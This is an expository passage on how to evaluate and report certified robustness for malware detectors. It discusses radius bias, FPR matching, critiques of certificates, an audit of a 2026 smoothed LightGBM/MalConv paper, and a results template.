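The radius grows very quickly as a vote approaches unanimity, so a developer can increase the average radius by concentrating on easy images. Raising an image's correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising them from 0% to 76%. Sun and colleagues deliberately used this effect by discarding hard images during training and giving easy ones more weight. At a medium noise level on CIFAR-10, their average radius was 0.760, slightly above the previous best of 0.757 and far above the 0.562 from ordinary training with noise. But accuracy on unaltered images was 59.3%, against 68.7% for ordinary training. Their method certified fewer images at a radius of 0.25 (54.8% against 57.6%) and many more at 1.0 (38.9% against 23.7%).

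Holding the FPR equal prevents a malware detector from winning by flagging everything, but the average certified radius is still biased towards easy files. Suppose one detector certifies half of all malware at 600 bytes and another certifies 90% at 300 bytes, with uncertified files counted as zero. The first has the larger average radius, 300 bytes compared with 270. But if an attacker can change at most 128 bytes, the second guarantees detection of 90% of malware and the first only 50%.

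Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each radius. This suits a comparison of training methods, but an operator runs one model with one noise level, so curves used to choose between detectors should each come from a single model. If the number of copies may change, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares. If one model's vote shares are at least as high as another's throughout the distribution, it will have the better certificates for any number of copies. For a detector, the relevant shares are the malware vote shares of malicious files, measured after matching the FPRs.

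Unequal tuning can distort a comparison even when every result is a certificate. *CTBENCH* (2024) retested methods for training certifiable models, using shared settings and careful tuning for all of them. Nearly every method did better than its original paper had reported, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably. A researcher who tunes a robust model should spend similar effort on the standard model.

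### What a certificate is worth to an operator

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that a certificate shows how far an input is from a different verdict, not whether the present verdict is correct, so malware that has already evaded a detector can be certified as benign.

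This objection applies to an operator who reads a certificate on an incoming file as proof that the file is safe, since operators don't have labels for new files. It doesn't undermine certified TPR, because the researcher knows which test files are malicious and counts only those that the detector flags.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that operators who trust a guarantee may neglect other protections, even though the guarantee covers only one threat model. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where evasion is impossible and can search elsewhere. They want research to start from actual applications, and they recommend giving access to certificates only to people already trusted with the model. A public comparison can follow the recommendation on access by publishing rates for the whole test set and withholding the radius for each file.

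*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an arms race in which new attacks keep defeating new defences. The main argument for certificates is that a valid one ends this race within its threat model. Testing could not replace a certificate, since Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every file within 128 edits of one original would take more than 10^308 queries.

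Huang and colleagues also defend limits on the size of changes, which Gimenez and colleagues consider unrealistic. They argue that many attacks make small edits in sequence, so a larger total change usually takes the attacker more steps. This argument is reasonable for such attacks but much weaker for GAMMA, which can add megabytes of benign content with little effort. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes remains an open problem.

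The two sides overlap more than this suggests. Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote both *RS-Del* and the 2025 position paper, and Cullen and colleagues mainly want researchers to describe certificates more carefully and find better uses for them.

### Auditing a 2026 malware detector

Besides the smoothed MalConv model discussed earlier, Giri and colleagues' April 2026 paper presents a smoothed LightGBM detector with certificates. A reader can recover the LightGBM model's confusion matrix from its accuracy, precision and TPR:

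1. The test set is a fifth of the data, so it has about 5,290 of the 26,452 malicious files.
2. The base model's TPR of 99.77% means 5,278 detections and 12 misses.
3. Its precision of 99.72% means 5,293 alarms, of which 15 are false.
4. The accuracy figures across all the tests imply that about 49.4% of the files are malicious, so there are about 5,420 benign ones.
5. The FPR is 15 out of 5,420, or 0.28%.

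The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Missed malware | False alarms | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, base | 12 | 15 | 99.77% | 0.28% |
| LightGBM, smoothed | 7 | 13 | 99.87% | 0.24% |
| MalConv, base | about 40 | about 100 | 99.26% | 1.8% |
| MalConv, smoothed | about 150 | about 25 | 97.11% | 0.5% |

The two LightGBM models ran at nearly the same FPR, so their TPRs are comparable. On unaltered files, the smoothed model missed only five fewer malware files than the base model, a result the paper describes as slightly better. Even if the smoothed model caught everything the base model caught, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. The MalConv models had very different FPRs, so their TPRs can't be compared directly.

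The attack results give little reason to prefer either LightGBM model. After PyMetaEngine rewrote the malware, the base model detected 99.80% and the smoothed model 99.86%, almost the same as before the rewriting. The paper nevertheless concludes that this kind of rewriting significantly degrades the base model. The TPR fell to 94.77% only when the researchers also added random noise to the features extracted from each file. An attacker can't add such noise directly, because the altered features might not correspond to any working program.

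The noise tests do show some benefit. When noise affected 40% of the feature groups, the base LightGBM model had a TPR of 87.0% and an FPR of about 6.5%, while the smoothed model had a TPR of 99.6% and an FPR of about 1.0%. But Giri and colleagues had trained the smoothed model on similar noise, and random noise is much weaker than an attack that searches for a way past the detector.

The noise test doesn't measure evasion for MalConv. With 40% of bytes corrupted, the base model's accuracy fell to 65.5%, but its TPR rose to 100%, so all its errors were false alarms. The researchers had corrupted the benign files too, which an attacker trying to hide malware has no reason to do, and the model flagged about 68% of them.

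It's also unclear which smoothed LightGBM model the results describe. The method section specifies 15 altered copies of each malicious training file, with 20% of the feature groups removed and a noise level of 0.3. The experiments section gives five copies, 10% and 0.15.

The certificates may also be invalid. As noted earlier, the radius formula doesn't fit the detector's noise. Giri and colleagues also searched for the noise level that gave each file the largest radius. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains why this can invalidate a certificate. An altered file inside the claimed radius may get a different noise level from the original, and therefore a different verdict.

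With a noise level of 0.3 and all 50 copies in agreement, the formula gives a radius of about 0.3, which would offer little protection even if the certificate were valid. The features include whole numbers such as the file's size in bytes, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, adding a single byte would change that feature by 1, which exceeds the radius.

Neither LightGBM model therefore has a usable certified TPR. Against program rewriting, the base model's TPR range is 0% to 99.80% and the smoothed model's is 0% to 99.86%, so these results can't show which model is more robust.

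### A results table to fill in

The table below is for one target FPR and one threat model with a maximum change of r. A researcher who tests several FPRs or values of r needs a copy for each. A model without certificates gets a certified TPR of 0%. If the threat model has no size limit, the researcher can list the allowed changes instead of r.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and smoothing settings | | |
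| Threshold or thresholds | | |
| Source and number of benign files used to set them | | |
| Target FPR | | |
| Realised FPR on test files, with 95% interval | | |
| TPR on unaltered malware, with 95% interval | | |
| Allowed changes and maximum size r | | |
| Certified TPR at r, with confidence level per file | | |
| Attacks tried within r, with access and number of attempts | | |
| TPR when any of these attacks counts as an evasion | | |
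| Range for the TPR under the worst attack within r | | |
| TPR under attacks outside this threat model, listed separately | | |
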